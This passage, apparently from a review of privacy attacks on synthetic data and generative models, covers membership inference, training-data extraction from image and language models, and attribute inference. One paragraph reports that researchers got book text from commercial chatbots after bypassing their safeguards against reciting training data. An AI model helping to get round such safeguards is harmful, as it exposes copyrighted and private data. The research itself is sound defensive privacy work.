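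These results are compatible because most of the recovered rows were common. In the Adult data, the attack recovered 784 of the 1,892 rows that occurred more than three times (41%), but only 510 of the 25,130 rows that occurred once (2.0%, though the paper prints 0.6%). A generator learns a common combination of values from many people and outputs it often, so that combination stands out in the published table.

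In the table of eight patients, the easiest rows to recover would be the lung-disease row that patients 1 and 2 share and the fracture row that patients 5 and 6 share. But recovering the fracture row reveals hardly anything about patient 5, because patient 6 has the same row. Membership attacks, by contrast, work best on rare records like patient 8's. The number of recovered rows is therefore a poor measure of how many people a release exposes.

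The 510 unique rows are more worrying, since each belongs to only one person in the training data. To find out why a GAN produces such rows, Hu and colleagues took five unique rows from each dataset, including some that the GAN produced unusually often, and trained 20 GANs with each row and 20 without it. The GANs trained without a row produced it about as often as those trained with it, presumably from patterns in other people's records. This supports the argument that an exact match is often a coincidence. But five rows per dataset are too few to rule out exceptions, and we can learn little about an outlier like patient 8 from rows that fit the general pattern.

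Hu and colleagues tested a defense in which the holder deletes every synthetic row that matches a real one. This defense stops this attack, but it could leak information in another way. If a very common combination of values were missing from a large synthetic table, an attacker who knew about the filter could infer that someone in the real data had it.

### Attackers without real data

Reference data may be hard to find for a rare disease or a bank's transactions. In *Synthetic is all you need* (2023), Guépin, Meeus and colleagues therefore ran the shadow-model attack using only the published synthetic table. The attacker trains a second generator on that table and builds the shadow datasets from the records it produces. The attacker must still have the target's record and know what kind of generator the data holder used.

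The experiments used tables of 1,000 people from the Adult data and the UK census, with two kinds of generator. The targets were the ten most isolated records in each dataset. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The published table only | 62.8% |
| Unlimited queries to the generator | 65.5% |
| Real records from the same population | 77.1% |

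One reason for the lower scores is what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If patient 8 was in the real table, the published table probably contains malaria, and so do the records that the attacker draws from the second generator. Malaria then appears even in the shadow datasets meant to represent the case without patient 8, which makes them harder to tell apart from the ones with patient 8.

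When Guépin and colleagues removed this problem by giving the attacker synthetic data from a generator trained without the target, accuracy rose to 85.8%, but a real attacker couldn't count on having such data. They suggest that an attacker might delete the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, but they didn't test this.

An accuracy of 62.8% on the most vulnerable records shows a leak, but not one that is very useful to an attacker. If the attack is equally accurate on members and non-members, and one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than 2% of the records it flags as members would be members.

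*When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) claims that an attacker can infer membership with even less knowledge. The attacker collects synthetic records, clusters them and uses the most central record of each cluster, called its medoid, as a stand-in for real records nearby. Mustaquim and colleagues evaluated the attack by measuring the distance from each medoid to the closest real record. On the Adult data, the median distance was zero to four decimal places for GReaT, a language model that generates tables, and 0.11 for PATEGAN, which has differential privacy.

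These distances don't show that anyone's membership leaked. Medoids come from the densest parts of the data, so they would be close to many real people whether or not those people were in the training data. Mustaquim and colleagues trained every generator on the full dataset, which left no non-members for comparison. On the Adult data, medoids from PrivBayes, another generator with differential privacy, were slightly closer to real records than those from the unprotected CTGAN (median distances of 0.014 and 0.017). This makes sense if the distance mostly measures how well a generator learned the common patterns, but would be strange if it measured leakage.

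The reported success rates are also unreliable. The paper's summary says that 45% to 60% of medoids from GReaT and CTGAN were within 0.1 of a real record on two datasets, but its table of distances shows every GReaT medoid on the Adult data within 0.07.

### The MIDST contest

Contests give a better idea of what skilled attackers can do, because the entrants have a reason to look for the strongest attack. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which entrants attacked diffusion models that generate tables. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, ran it from December 2024 to February 2025 and received over 700 submissions from 71 participants.

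The organisers trained the models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. White-box entrants received the target models and their synthetic data, while "black-box" entrants received the synthetic data without the target models. Everyone also received 30 shadow models of each kind with their training data, so the black-box entrants knew much more than someone who simply downloads a synthetic file. The score was the share of members found at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10%. These are the winning scores:

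| Data | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 46% | 25% |
| Several linked tables | 35% | 23% |

Keeping the model private helped a great deal, cutting the attacker's gain over guessing from 36 percentage points to 15 for single tables. That is still a clear leak, and these training sets were larger than those in many earlier experiments.

A 10% false positive rate is too high for searching a large population, though. If one candidate transaction in a hundred were in the training data, only 2.5% of the transactions that the best black-box attack flagged as training data would be correctly identified, and 4.4% of those that the best white-box attack flagged. The published scores don't show how the attacks performed at the much lower false positive rates that such a search would need.

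The same team won all four tracks. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that existing attacks on image diffusion models were ineffective on tables, and that the random noise used to start the attack strongly affected its success. The team therefore trained a classifier on the target model's errors across many noise samples and denoising steps. A data holder who tested a model only with the existing attacks would have underestimated the risk.

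Shafieinejad and colleagues don't know whether diffusion models leak more than other generators, because the contest included only diffusion models. Of the two single-table models, TabDDPM and TabSyn, most entrants attacked only TabDDPM. The few who attacked both scored lower on TabSyn, but that may be because TabSyn received less attention.

### Databases with several tables

The lower scores for linked tables are surprising because those entrants had more information. *Finding Connections* notes that the strongest attacks in the contest ignored the additional tables, and argues that attacks on single rows miss part of the leak. A bank customer may have one row in a table of customers and hundreds in a table of transactions. If the holder puts either all of a customer's rows or none of them in the training data, showing that one row was included shows that all of them were.

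Its attack, MT-MIA, needs only the synthetic database and its schema (the list of tables and the links between them). The attacker trains a neural network to compress each synthetic customer, including all linked rows, into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. The attacker then compresses the target the same way and measures its distance to the closest synthetic customer.

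The tests used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Against RelDiff, a diffusion model for whole databases, MT-MIA found about 15% of the members in Californian census data without a false alarm, while the best single-table attack found none. Against ClavaDDPM, the model in the contest's multi-table tracks, MT-MIA found 7% on the same data but only 1% on Airbnb data.

The 15% result is one of the strongest for an attacker who has only synthetic data. The attack raised no false alarms among 1,000 non-members, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even at that rate, about a third of its accusations would be correct if 1% of candidates were members, and about 85% if 10% were. However, the 15% result comes from one generator and one dataset, and the Airbnb result shows how much the risk can vary.

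*Finding Connections* also has a made-up example in which members have 100 transactions each and non-members have one. MT-MIA reaches an AUC of 0.999 on it, while single-table attacks do no better than guessing. Because the two groups differ before anyone trains a generator, the example shows that MT-MIA can use links between tables, but not that generators leak information through them.

### How much each condition matters

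The table below shows roughly how much each of five conditions affects the risk. The figures come from different attacks and datasets, so they can't be ranked. The training-length figure comes from a white-box attack, because van Breugel and colleagues show the effect for synthetic data only as a curve.

| Condition | Change | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synthetic records | From 1 to 10 per real record | Hu and colleagues identified 33% of collisions instead of 22%, at 90% precision |
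| Training-set size | From 512 to 8,192 patients | Chen and colleagues' AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.56 |
| Training length | From 250 to 400 passes through the data | Hayes and colleagues' white-box attack went from finding few members to finding 80% |
| Attacker's data | Real records in addition to the published table | Guépin and colleagues' accuracy rose from 62.8% to 77.1% |
| Attacker's access | The model in addition to its synthetic data | The winning score for single tables in MIDST rose from 25% to 46% |

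Publishing fewer records seems to be a weak defense unless the number is very small. When Hu and colleagues cut the synthetic table to a quarter of the real table's size, their attack still recovered 1,409 rows, compared with 1,565 from a full-sized table. The theoretical n/m rate limits what a holder can guarantee, but actual attacks need not improve at that rate.

Guépin and colleagues found that their attack's accuracy didn't change significantly as the number of synthetic records the attacker drew rose from 5,000 to 100,000. But the attack used the extra records only to build shadow datasets, and based each decision on 1,000 records from the target generator. The experiment therefore doesn't show that publishing 100,000 records would be as safe as publishing 5,000. In van Breugel and colleagues' tests, the DOMIAS attack improved with more synthetic records, because the attacker could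 estimate the generator's density more accurately.

More training data protects the average person against membership attacks. As the training set grew, the AUC of every attack that van Breugel and colleagues tried fell to almost 0.5. But Hu and colleagues' row recovery attack became more successful with more training data, because a larger real table has more rows for the synthetic ones to match, and the GAN learned the common patterns better. A hospital that doubled its training data could make its patients' membership harder to detect while publishing more rows that match real ones.

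Stopping training early has a similar limitation. It reduces overfitting, but it can't prevent matches that come from learning the population well. In van Breugel and colleagues' tests on a generator trained on 500 records, DOMIAS became more successful as training continued and the generator overfitted. Hu and colleagues, however, could already recover rows at the start of training, and on two of the three datasets their attack became slightly less successful after long training.

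The data holder controls only part of what an attacker knows. *TAMIS* (2025) contrasts DOMIAS, which needs reference data but no access to the generator, with a related attack, MAMA-MIA, which requires knowledge of the generator's type and all its settings. Ward and colleagues recommend keeping such details secret, since a shadow-model attacker needs them to train copies of the generator.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't stop every attack that uses shadow models. When Hu and colleagues attacked a GAN using a different type of shadow generator, the attack worked about as well as with the same type, except when the shadow generator modeled the data poorly. A holder also can't stop an attacker from getting similar records from another hospital, so van Breugel and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has enough of them to estimate the population accurately.

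## When generators reproduce their training data

The argument that synthetic data is private because its records don't correspond to real ones holds only if the generator's output is new. But generators sometimes output a training record or a near copy, which does correspond to a real record. Hu and colleagues found that an exact match in a coarse table is often a coincidence. A matching photograph or page of text is unlikely to be one, because the generator could have produced so many others.

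### Why models memorize some records

Duplication in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. Each time a record appears in training, the model gets slightly better at predicting it, so a record with 100 copies influences the model far more than a record with one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites estimates that language models may memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that duplication makes memorization more likely.

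Longer training has a similar effect because the model is trained on each record more times, but this doesn't fully explain memorization. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked Pythia-1B, an open language model, through training and found that a lot of the memorization happened early, so stopping sooner would have left much of it in place.

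Larger models also have more capacity to memorize details of their training data. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2025) tried to recover 1,000 email addresses from Pythia models of three sizes. They got 36 from the model with 410 million parameters, 41 from the 1.4-billion model and 48 from the 2.8-billion model. The largest model was almost seven times the size of the smallest, and they recovered a third more addresses from it.

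Memorization also depends on a record's content. A model trained on English text can predict most of an ordinary sentence without storing it, but it can predict an account number only by storing the digits. A model is therefore more likely to store rare strings in its parameters, though it may not reproduce them in its ordinary output.

### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, gave the first large demonstration of copying by image generators. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from text prompts and had learned from 160 million captioned images. They measured the distance between two images as

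√( (1/d) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the images' pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. An output counted as a copy if its distance to a training image was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. A new but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count, so the definition misses some outputs that people might object to.

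The attack has four steps:

1. Find the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data and take their captions.
2. Generate 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.
3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 images are nearly identical. Each image starts from different random noise, so the images normally differ, and close agreement suggests that the model has stored one.
4. Compare the flagged images with the training data.

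Nasr and colleagues found 94 copies by the distance rule and raised the total to 109 by inspecting images by eye. That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, although they used the captions most likely to work. More than half of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most isolated images instead, they recovered none.

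They had more success with Imagen, a larger model that was not public. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images with the most duplicates. We can't fairly compare this rate with Stable Diffusion's much lower one, because the 350,000 captions used to test Stable Diffusion included those of many images with fewer duplicates. The isolated images make a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 it was tested on, each of which occurred only once in its training data. These three cases are the closest to patient 8's, and they show that a model can copy an image that has no duplicates. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset, but since the two models differed in all three, we can't tell which mattered most.

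### GANs and diffusion models

Nasr and colleagues also compared different kinds of generator, using the small object pictures from Hayes and colleagues' attacks. They generated about a million images from each of seven models that other researchers had trained, and counted how many training images each model reproduced. A fixed distance limit didn't work for identifying copies, because any two pictures of plain blue sky are close to each other. Instead, they counted an output as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next closest ones.

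| Model | Kind | Image quality (FID, lower is better) | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

At the same image quality, the diffusion model copied twice as many images as the GAN. This is probably because a GAN's generator never receives the training images and learns only from the discriminator's feedback, while a diffusion model is trained to rebuild the images themselves. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better generators copy more. The results from seven models support this only weakly, because the best GAN copied the most images but the second best copied fewer than two much worse ones.

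A white-box attack based on the model's loss gave the same ranking. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified about 50% of a diffusion model's training images and under 30% of a GAN's, even with access to the GAN's discriminator. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified over 70% of the diffusion model's training images, while attacks on the best classifiers of the same images identified under 20%. Part of that gap may come from diffusion models' much longer training.

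However, changing the generator does not protect everyone. In a separate test, diffusion models copied 1,280 of the object pictures and a GAN copied 361. They had 244 copied pictures in common, compared with about ten expected by chance. Some records seem easy to memorize whichever model is trained on them.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduced copying somewhat. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 training pictures and retrained the model, the number of copies the model produced fell from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger benefit for models like Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more on duplication.

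Duplicated pictures were also the hardest targets for membership inference, because an attacker can't tell which copy the model learned from. Hu and colleagues' tables showed the same contrast between copying and membership inference.

### Later image generators

Developers responded by removing duplicates from training data, but this did not end the problem. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from systems including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. He found that even systems whose developers had removed duplicates produced "template verbatims", his term for partial copies that reproduce most of a training image. A simple comparison of whole images misses these copies, so the checker has to find the matching training image and mask the parts that vary.

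An outsider could not easily repeat most of these attacks. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or heavy filtering of the output. The test on object pictures, for instance, compared every output with the training data, which an attacker usually can't do.

The counts are also for models from 2023 or earlier, so they are not estimates for today's image generators. Chung and colleagues' 2025 comparison measured membership inference, not copying.

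### Text and books

Researchers usually test whether a language model reproduces training text by giving it 50 tokens of a passage and checking whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of the exact continuation instead of checking a single answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so even if the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the whole continuation has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰). They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

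They ran this test on 14 models with public parameters, starting at every tenth character of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It could produce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from only the first few words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use a control group to answer Morris and colleagues' objection that output alone is weak evidence of memorization. They run the same test on similar text that the model can't have trained on, and count only results beyond what these controls produce. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of training passages and 1.8% of controls, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably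 good predictions rather than memorization. A holdout provides the same correction for distance tests, and short matches in synthetic text need it too.

Comparison with the control group also reveals memorization that never appears in the output. For Llama 3.1 70B and books, a 50-token continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ could be too likely to explain without memorization. Sampling would practically never produce that continuation, but someone with the parameters and a candidate text can calculate its probability. Withholding the parameters therefore protects against a risk that checking the output can't reveal.

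Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on up to 13 books in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. When asked to continue the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it, with no need to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced text from the book only after their safeguards were bypassed, and the amount ranged from 4% to nearly all of it. Across all the books, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

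These results are strong evidence that a language model can store long texts, but weak evidence about private records. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorized, and famous books appear in the training data in many copies and quotations, while a patient's record may appear only once. However, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most earlier studies counted only exact matches, so their totals leave out copies with a word or two changed.

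### Digits in synthetic tables

Because a language model writes table rows as text, it can memorize a number digit by digit. Suppose the hospital's table also gives each patient's exact age, days in hospital and bill. Here are patient 8's values and two synthetic rows:

| Row | Age | Days | Bill | Characters that differ from patient 8's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 8 | 93 | 4 | 48317.26 | – |
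| Synthetic A | 61 | 9 | 48317.26 | 3 |
| Synthetic B | 92 | 4 | 50122.80 | 8 |

Row A is much stronger evidence that patient 8 was in the training data, because another patient is unlikely to have had exactly the same bill. An ordinary distance test would still rank row B closer, since it describes a patient of almost the same age with the same length of stay and a similar bill.

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a membership attack based on this idea. The attack counts the character changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn the target's row into the closest synthetic row, and predicts membership if the count is small. The attacker needs only the synthetic table and the target's record.

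The first attacks targeted models that receive a few real rows in the prompt and generate similar rows, so the members are the rows in the prompt. Each model generated 315 synthetic tables from 35 datasets, with 32, 64 or 128 real rows in each prompt.

| Generator | AUC, all tables | AUC, 20 most exposed tables | Members found with no false alarms, same 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
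| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

On one dataset, the attack separated members from non-members perfectly while attacks based on ordinary distances failed. The average table leaked much less, and leakage was worse when the prompt had fewer examples. Each test had at most 128 non-members, so the real false positive rate could exceed 2% even when a test produced no false alarms. TabPFN-v2 is trained on tables rather than text, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to ordinary language models.

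Models that learn from a whole table through fine-tuning leaked less. RealTabFormer leaked the most of these, and it had also produced many of the most exposed datasets in the Gen-LRA experiments. The attack's AUC against it ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 over five datasets, even though its training includes a check on the distance to the closest real record. It also produced the most useful data. For CTGAN and a variational autoencoder, which don't write rows as text, the AUC was about 0.5. That shows only that they resist this attack, since CTGAN exposed one of Stadler and colleagues' outliers almost completely.

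Ward and colleagues suggest that leakage grows with model size, because Llama 3.3 70B leaked the most from its prompt. Their fine-tuned models don't show this pattern. The average AUC was 0.54 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.53 for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

Two other conditions had clearer effects. Releasing ten times as many synthetic rows as real ones, instead of the same number, raised the attack's AUC against RealTabFormer by as much as 0.2. In artificial tables, the attack improved as the rows got longer, up to about 100 digits. A hospital could therefore reduce the risk by rounding bills and dropping identifiers before training, if its researchers don't need that detail.

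Ward and colleagues propose changing digits instead. Changing them at random after generation weakened the attack but damaged the data. Raising the probability of less likely digits during generation worked better, with little loss of accuracy. Neither method guarantees protection against other attacks.

### Fluent text and random strings

For free text, the records a model memorizes best are not always the ones its synthetic data exposes. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Canary's Echo* by inserting artificial records, called canaries, into collections of film reviews and news articles. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on each collection and used it to generate a synthetic collection of the same size.

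One study inserted canaries, texts planted to test for leakage, into a model's training data and compared an attacker who can see the model's token probabilities with one who has only its synthetic text. The second attacker counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and checks whether the canary's pairs are more common there than in text from models that may or may not have trained on it. With canaries inserted 12 times, the first attacker's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.999, and the second's was between 0.62 and 0.74. A canary had to occur at least eight times as often for the second attacker to detect it as well as the first.

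Meeus and colleagues then varied how surprising the canaries were. The attack on the model worked better with stranger canaries, because the model had to store more of each one. The attack on the synthetic text eventually got worse as the canaries became stranger, and for random strings it was no better than guessing. A model asked for film reviews starts with words that suit a film review, so it never reaches the point where a random string would follow. The researchers also excluded the least likely words at each step of generation, which probably suppressed random strings further.

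The researchers therefore designed canaries with a fluent opening and a strange ending. The opening makes the model likely to begin generating similar text, and the ending gives it something specific to memorize. On film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 with no fluent opening, 0.76 with a 30-word one, and 0.74 for canaries that were fluent throughout. The pattern was less regular on news articles, where a ten-word opening gave a lower AUC than none. The difference between fluent text and random strings is well supported, but the advantage of the mixed design is small and uncertain.

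The result need not contradict the finding that outliers are most exposed, because the two cases differ. Patient 8's malaria is one unusual value in a row that is otherwise easy to generate, while a random string requires dozens of unlikely choices in succession. If a hospital publishes synthetic doctors' notes, the most exposed patient may be one whose note begins like any other and then mentions something rare, and a test that uses only random strings would miss that patient.

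### Models trained on generated data

Some developers fine-tune a model on generated text to avoid using real text. Akkus and colleagues tested whether this could expose data that the model had already seen. They used Pythia models, whose original training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They had a large Pythia model complete the openings of real Enron emails, then fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on the results, asking the smaller models for people's addresses before and after fine-tuning.

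| Size of model | Addresses recovered before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 36 | 52 |
| 1.4 billion | 41 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 48 | 58 |

They conclude that the generated emails restored the models' memory of real ones. But they counted an address as recovered if it was similar to the real one. In their example, "jdoe" counts as a match for "jdoe13" at the same company. Fine-tuning on thousands of emails would teach a model how companies form addresses, and better guesses would raise the count even if the model recalled nothing.

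A second experiment makes guessing look more likely. Akkus and colleagues replaced the names and addresses with invented ones and used OPT, a model that had not trained on any emails. Fine-tuning again improved the results for some prompts. They take this as confirmation, but OPT could not have memorized Enron addresses it never trained on. It must have guessed the pattern or picked up addresses from the fine-tuning text. That text also seems to have included the real openings, so it was not fully synthetic. The study is a good reason to test a model after fine-tuning it on generated text, but it doesn't establish that such text brings out data memorized in earlier training.

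### What filtering removes

Copies are a tiny share of the output for most of the image generators here. Even the worst of the seven models reproduced only about 300 different training images in a million outputs. Defenders of synthetic data can also reply that a data holder can delete the copies. But even if copies are a small share of a large release, they can still contain many people's data.

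Deletion is also practical, since the hospital can use a filter like the one Hu and colleagues tested. It prevents the most serious harm, which is a stranger reading a patient's record straight from the file. The filter has to catch near-copies too, because one that deletes only exact matches would miss Webster's template verbatims and the synthetic row with patient 8's exact bill.

Filtering does much less against membership inference. If the hospital deleted every copy of patient 8's row from 1,000 synthetic rows with independently drawn columns, about 117 other malaria cases would still give patient 8 away. *The Canary's Echo* shows the same for text. Meeus and colleagues counted how many word sequences from a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic film reviews:

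| Length of sequence | Canary in the training data | Canary not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A filter that deleted every review sharing eight words with a training record would remove almost no reviews for matching a canary. Yet the attack had an AUC of 0.76 on these canaries, using slight changes in how often pairs of words occurred. Meeus and colleagues did not run the attack on filtered text, but there was hardly any copying for a filter to remove.

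Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that when no secrets are found in the output, the reason is often filtering rather than a lack of influence from the training data. Filtering also does not change the model, so anyone who gets the parameters can still look for what it memorized.

The remaining signal is weak for most people, though. The canaries in that test occurred 16 times each, and the attacker had four comparison models trained on the same reviews. Even so, at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found only 7% of the canaries. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, fewer than 7% of the candidates it flagged would be members. A hospital that filters its synthetic notes can reasonably claim to have removed recognisable copies. To claim that nobody can tell who was in the data, it would need to run a membership test on the filtered file, with targets that include fluent notes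 with rare details.

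## Whether inferring an attribute exposes a person or describes a population

An attacker may be able to guess a person's diagnosis even if nobody can find a copied record or tell who was in the data. If a hospital's synthetic data shows that most smokers in their 70s have lung disease, an attacker who guesses that a 74-year-old smoker has it will usually be right, even if that person has never been to the hospital. Attribute inference is the most disputed privacy test because a correct guess may not depend on the person's own record.

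### Accuracy with and without the record

As in the European regulators' draft test, the proper comparison is between releases made with and without the target's record. The leak is the attack's accuracy with the record minus its accuracy without it. Suppose the results over 1,000 smokers are as follows:

| What the attacker has | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No release, only general knowledge | 60% |
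| Synthetic data made without the person's record | 88% |
| Synthetic data made with the person's record | 90% |

Only 2 of the 90 points are due to participation, since the attacker would have guessed 88% of diagnoses correctly if the person had stayed out. Reporting that the attack "recovers 90% of diagnoses" would therefore badly overstate the leak. But synthetic data isn't safe just because all its values are fake. The attacker guesses 20 more people correctly when their records are used, and those 20 may be people like patient 8, whose diagnosis nobody could have guessed otherwise.

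An attack's accuracy has to be compared with a good baseline. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that infers people's sex from their profession and is right 98% of the time about construction workers. Because 98% of construction workers in the example are men, the attack reveals nothing specific to any one of them, though it would seem to leak a great deal if compared with a coin toss.

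They describe how a weak baseline misled even the US Census Bureau. In 2021 its chief scientist, John Abowd, argued that attackers could infer people's race and ethnicity from the published 2010 census tables. Francis then showed that guessing each census block's majority group did better. Abowd and colleagues later set aside everyone who belonged to their block's majority and compared the attack with random guessing among the rest. They could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population.

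That is still several hundred thousand people, and an average over everyone would hide them. Francis and Wagner therefore measure how precise an attack is on the people it is most confident about, and how many people that covers. In their tests, this flagged more than a quarter of the attacks as risky when the older method had rated them safe.

Their baseline is debatable, though. They compare the attack with the best prediction possible from everyone else's real records. Suppose an attacker with synthetic data is right 80% of the time if the target's record was used to generate the data and 70% of the time if it wasn't, but a model trained on the other real records would be right 85% of the time. Their method would find no leak, even though including the target's record raised the attacker's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

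### Model inversion

The same problem arises with predictive models. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, examined a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from their background and two genes. They showed that someone who knows a patient's dose can run the model backwards to guess a gene, an attack they called model inversion:

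1. Fill in each possible variant of the gene and let the model predict a dose.
2. Compare each prediction with the patient's actual dose.
3. Weight each variant by how common it is, and choose the likeliest.

In symbols, the attacker picks the variant with the largest value of

p(dose | variant, background) × p(variant)

The first factor comes from the regression and its published error rate, and the second from published statistics. If the model predicts 40, 30 and 20 mg a week for the three variants and the patient takes 21 mg, the third variant is the best guess unless it is very rare.

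These are the results for one of the genes, VKORC1, when the attacker knew everything about the patient except the genes:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common variant | 36% |
| Model inversion, patients outside the training data | About 55% |
| Model inversion, patients in the training data | 58% |
| A model trained on the real records to predict the gene | About 63% |

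Fredrikson and colleagues emphasised the 22-point gain over guessing the most common variant. Francis and Wagner reply that the correct figure for the gain is 3 points, and that the study's conclusion about the risk was therefore wrong. This is a little unfair to Fredrikson and colleagues, who reported the 3-point gap themselves and found that it persisted when they split the data differently. But the other 19 points apply equally to warfarin patients who were never in the study. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common variant.

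Participation mattered much more in a later attack on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used trees that people had published on BigML, a machine-learning service. Each tree came with the number of training records that had followed each path. One tree was based on a survey that asked 553 Americans how they liked their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The researchers used responses from the 332 people who had answered both.

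The attack used the counts and a person's other answers to identify 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, or about 12, with no false positives. On a larger survey about marriage, it again had no false positives but identified only 0.7% of the people who had watched pornographic films. When the researchers trained their own trees on half of each survey, the attack was far more precise for people in that half than for the rest. This is a real leak about participants, though a small one in the larger survey. The attack also depended on the counts, since without them about 60% of its positive predictions in the larger survey were false.

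### The imputation objection

Statisticians have long filled gaps in surveys by predicting missing answers from the other answers, a method called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that most attribute inference attacks do the same thing. These attacks usually assume that the attacker has records from the same population as the target model's training data. The attacker could train an imputation model on those records without using the target model.

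They compared the two approaches on census records and Texas hospital records. The attacks could query a classifier but not see its parameters. These are the accuracies:

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Texas: gender | Texas: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the classifier | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Best attack on the classifier | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

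The best attack combined imputation with the classifier's confidence and did 1 to 5 points better than imputation alone. The other three attacks mostly did worse than guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans report that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data, so even the 5-point gain seems to reflect patterns in the population.

This is a strong objection to those attacks, but it doesn't show that models never leak attributes. The decision-tree attack did much better on participants, and it used information that an attacker with only queries would not have.

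### The same task on synthetic records

Synthetic data makes this kind of guess easier. A warfarin model outputs a dose, so the attacker has to work backwards from it to the gene. A synthetic table includes the gene as a column, and the attacker can read it from the records of patients with the same background and dose.

Fredrikson and colleagues' warfarin study compared regressions with synthetic tables made from the same patients' data, using differential privacy at the same values of ε for both. The synthetic tables came from a histogram, a noisy count of how many patients had each combination of values. At best, the attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly for about 63% of patients from the synthetic data and for 55% to 60% from the regression.

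The synthetic tables also revealed more about participants. The attack's AUC was 3.9 to 5.9 points higher on patients in the training data than on others, while the gap was only 3.7 points for an ordinary regression with no differential privacy. These results come from one dataset and an old, simple generator. A generator that loses the relationship between the gene and the other columns would give the attacker less information.

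Attackers have several ways to use a synthetic table. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe three:

- Find the synthetic records that match what the attacker knows, and see whether they agree on the unknown value.
- Copy the unknown value from the most similar synthetic record.
- Complete the target's record with each possible value, and run a membership test on each version.

The first two can succeed without any leak about the target. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) therefore trains two simple classifiers, one on the synthetic data and one on separate real records. Each predicts the missing value from the five most similar records, and the paper counts as leakage only the amount by which the classifier trained on synthetic data does better. This is a reasonable check, but it depends on the separate records being equally informative. If there are too few of them, ordinary population patterns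 will look like leakage.

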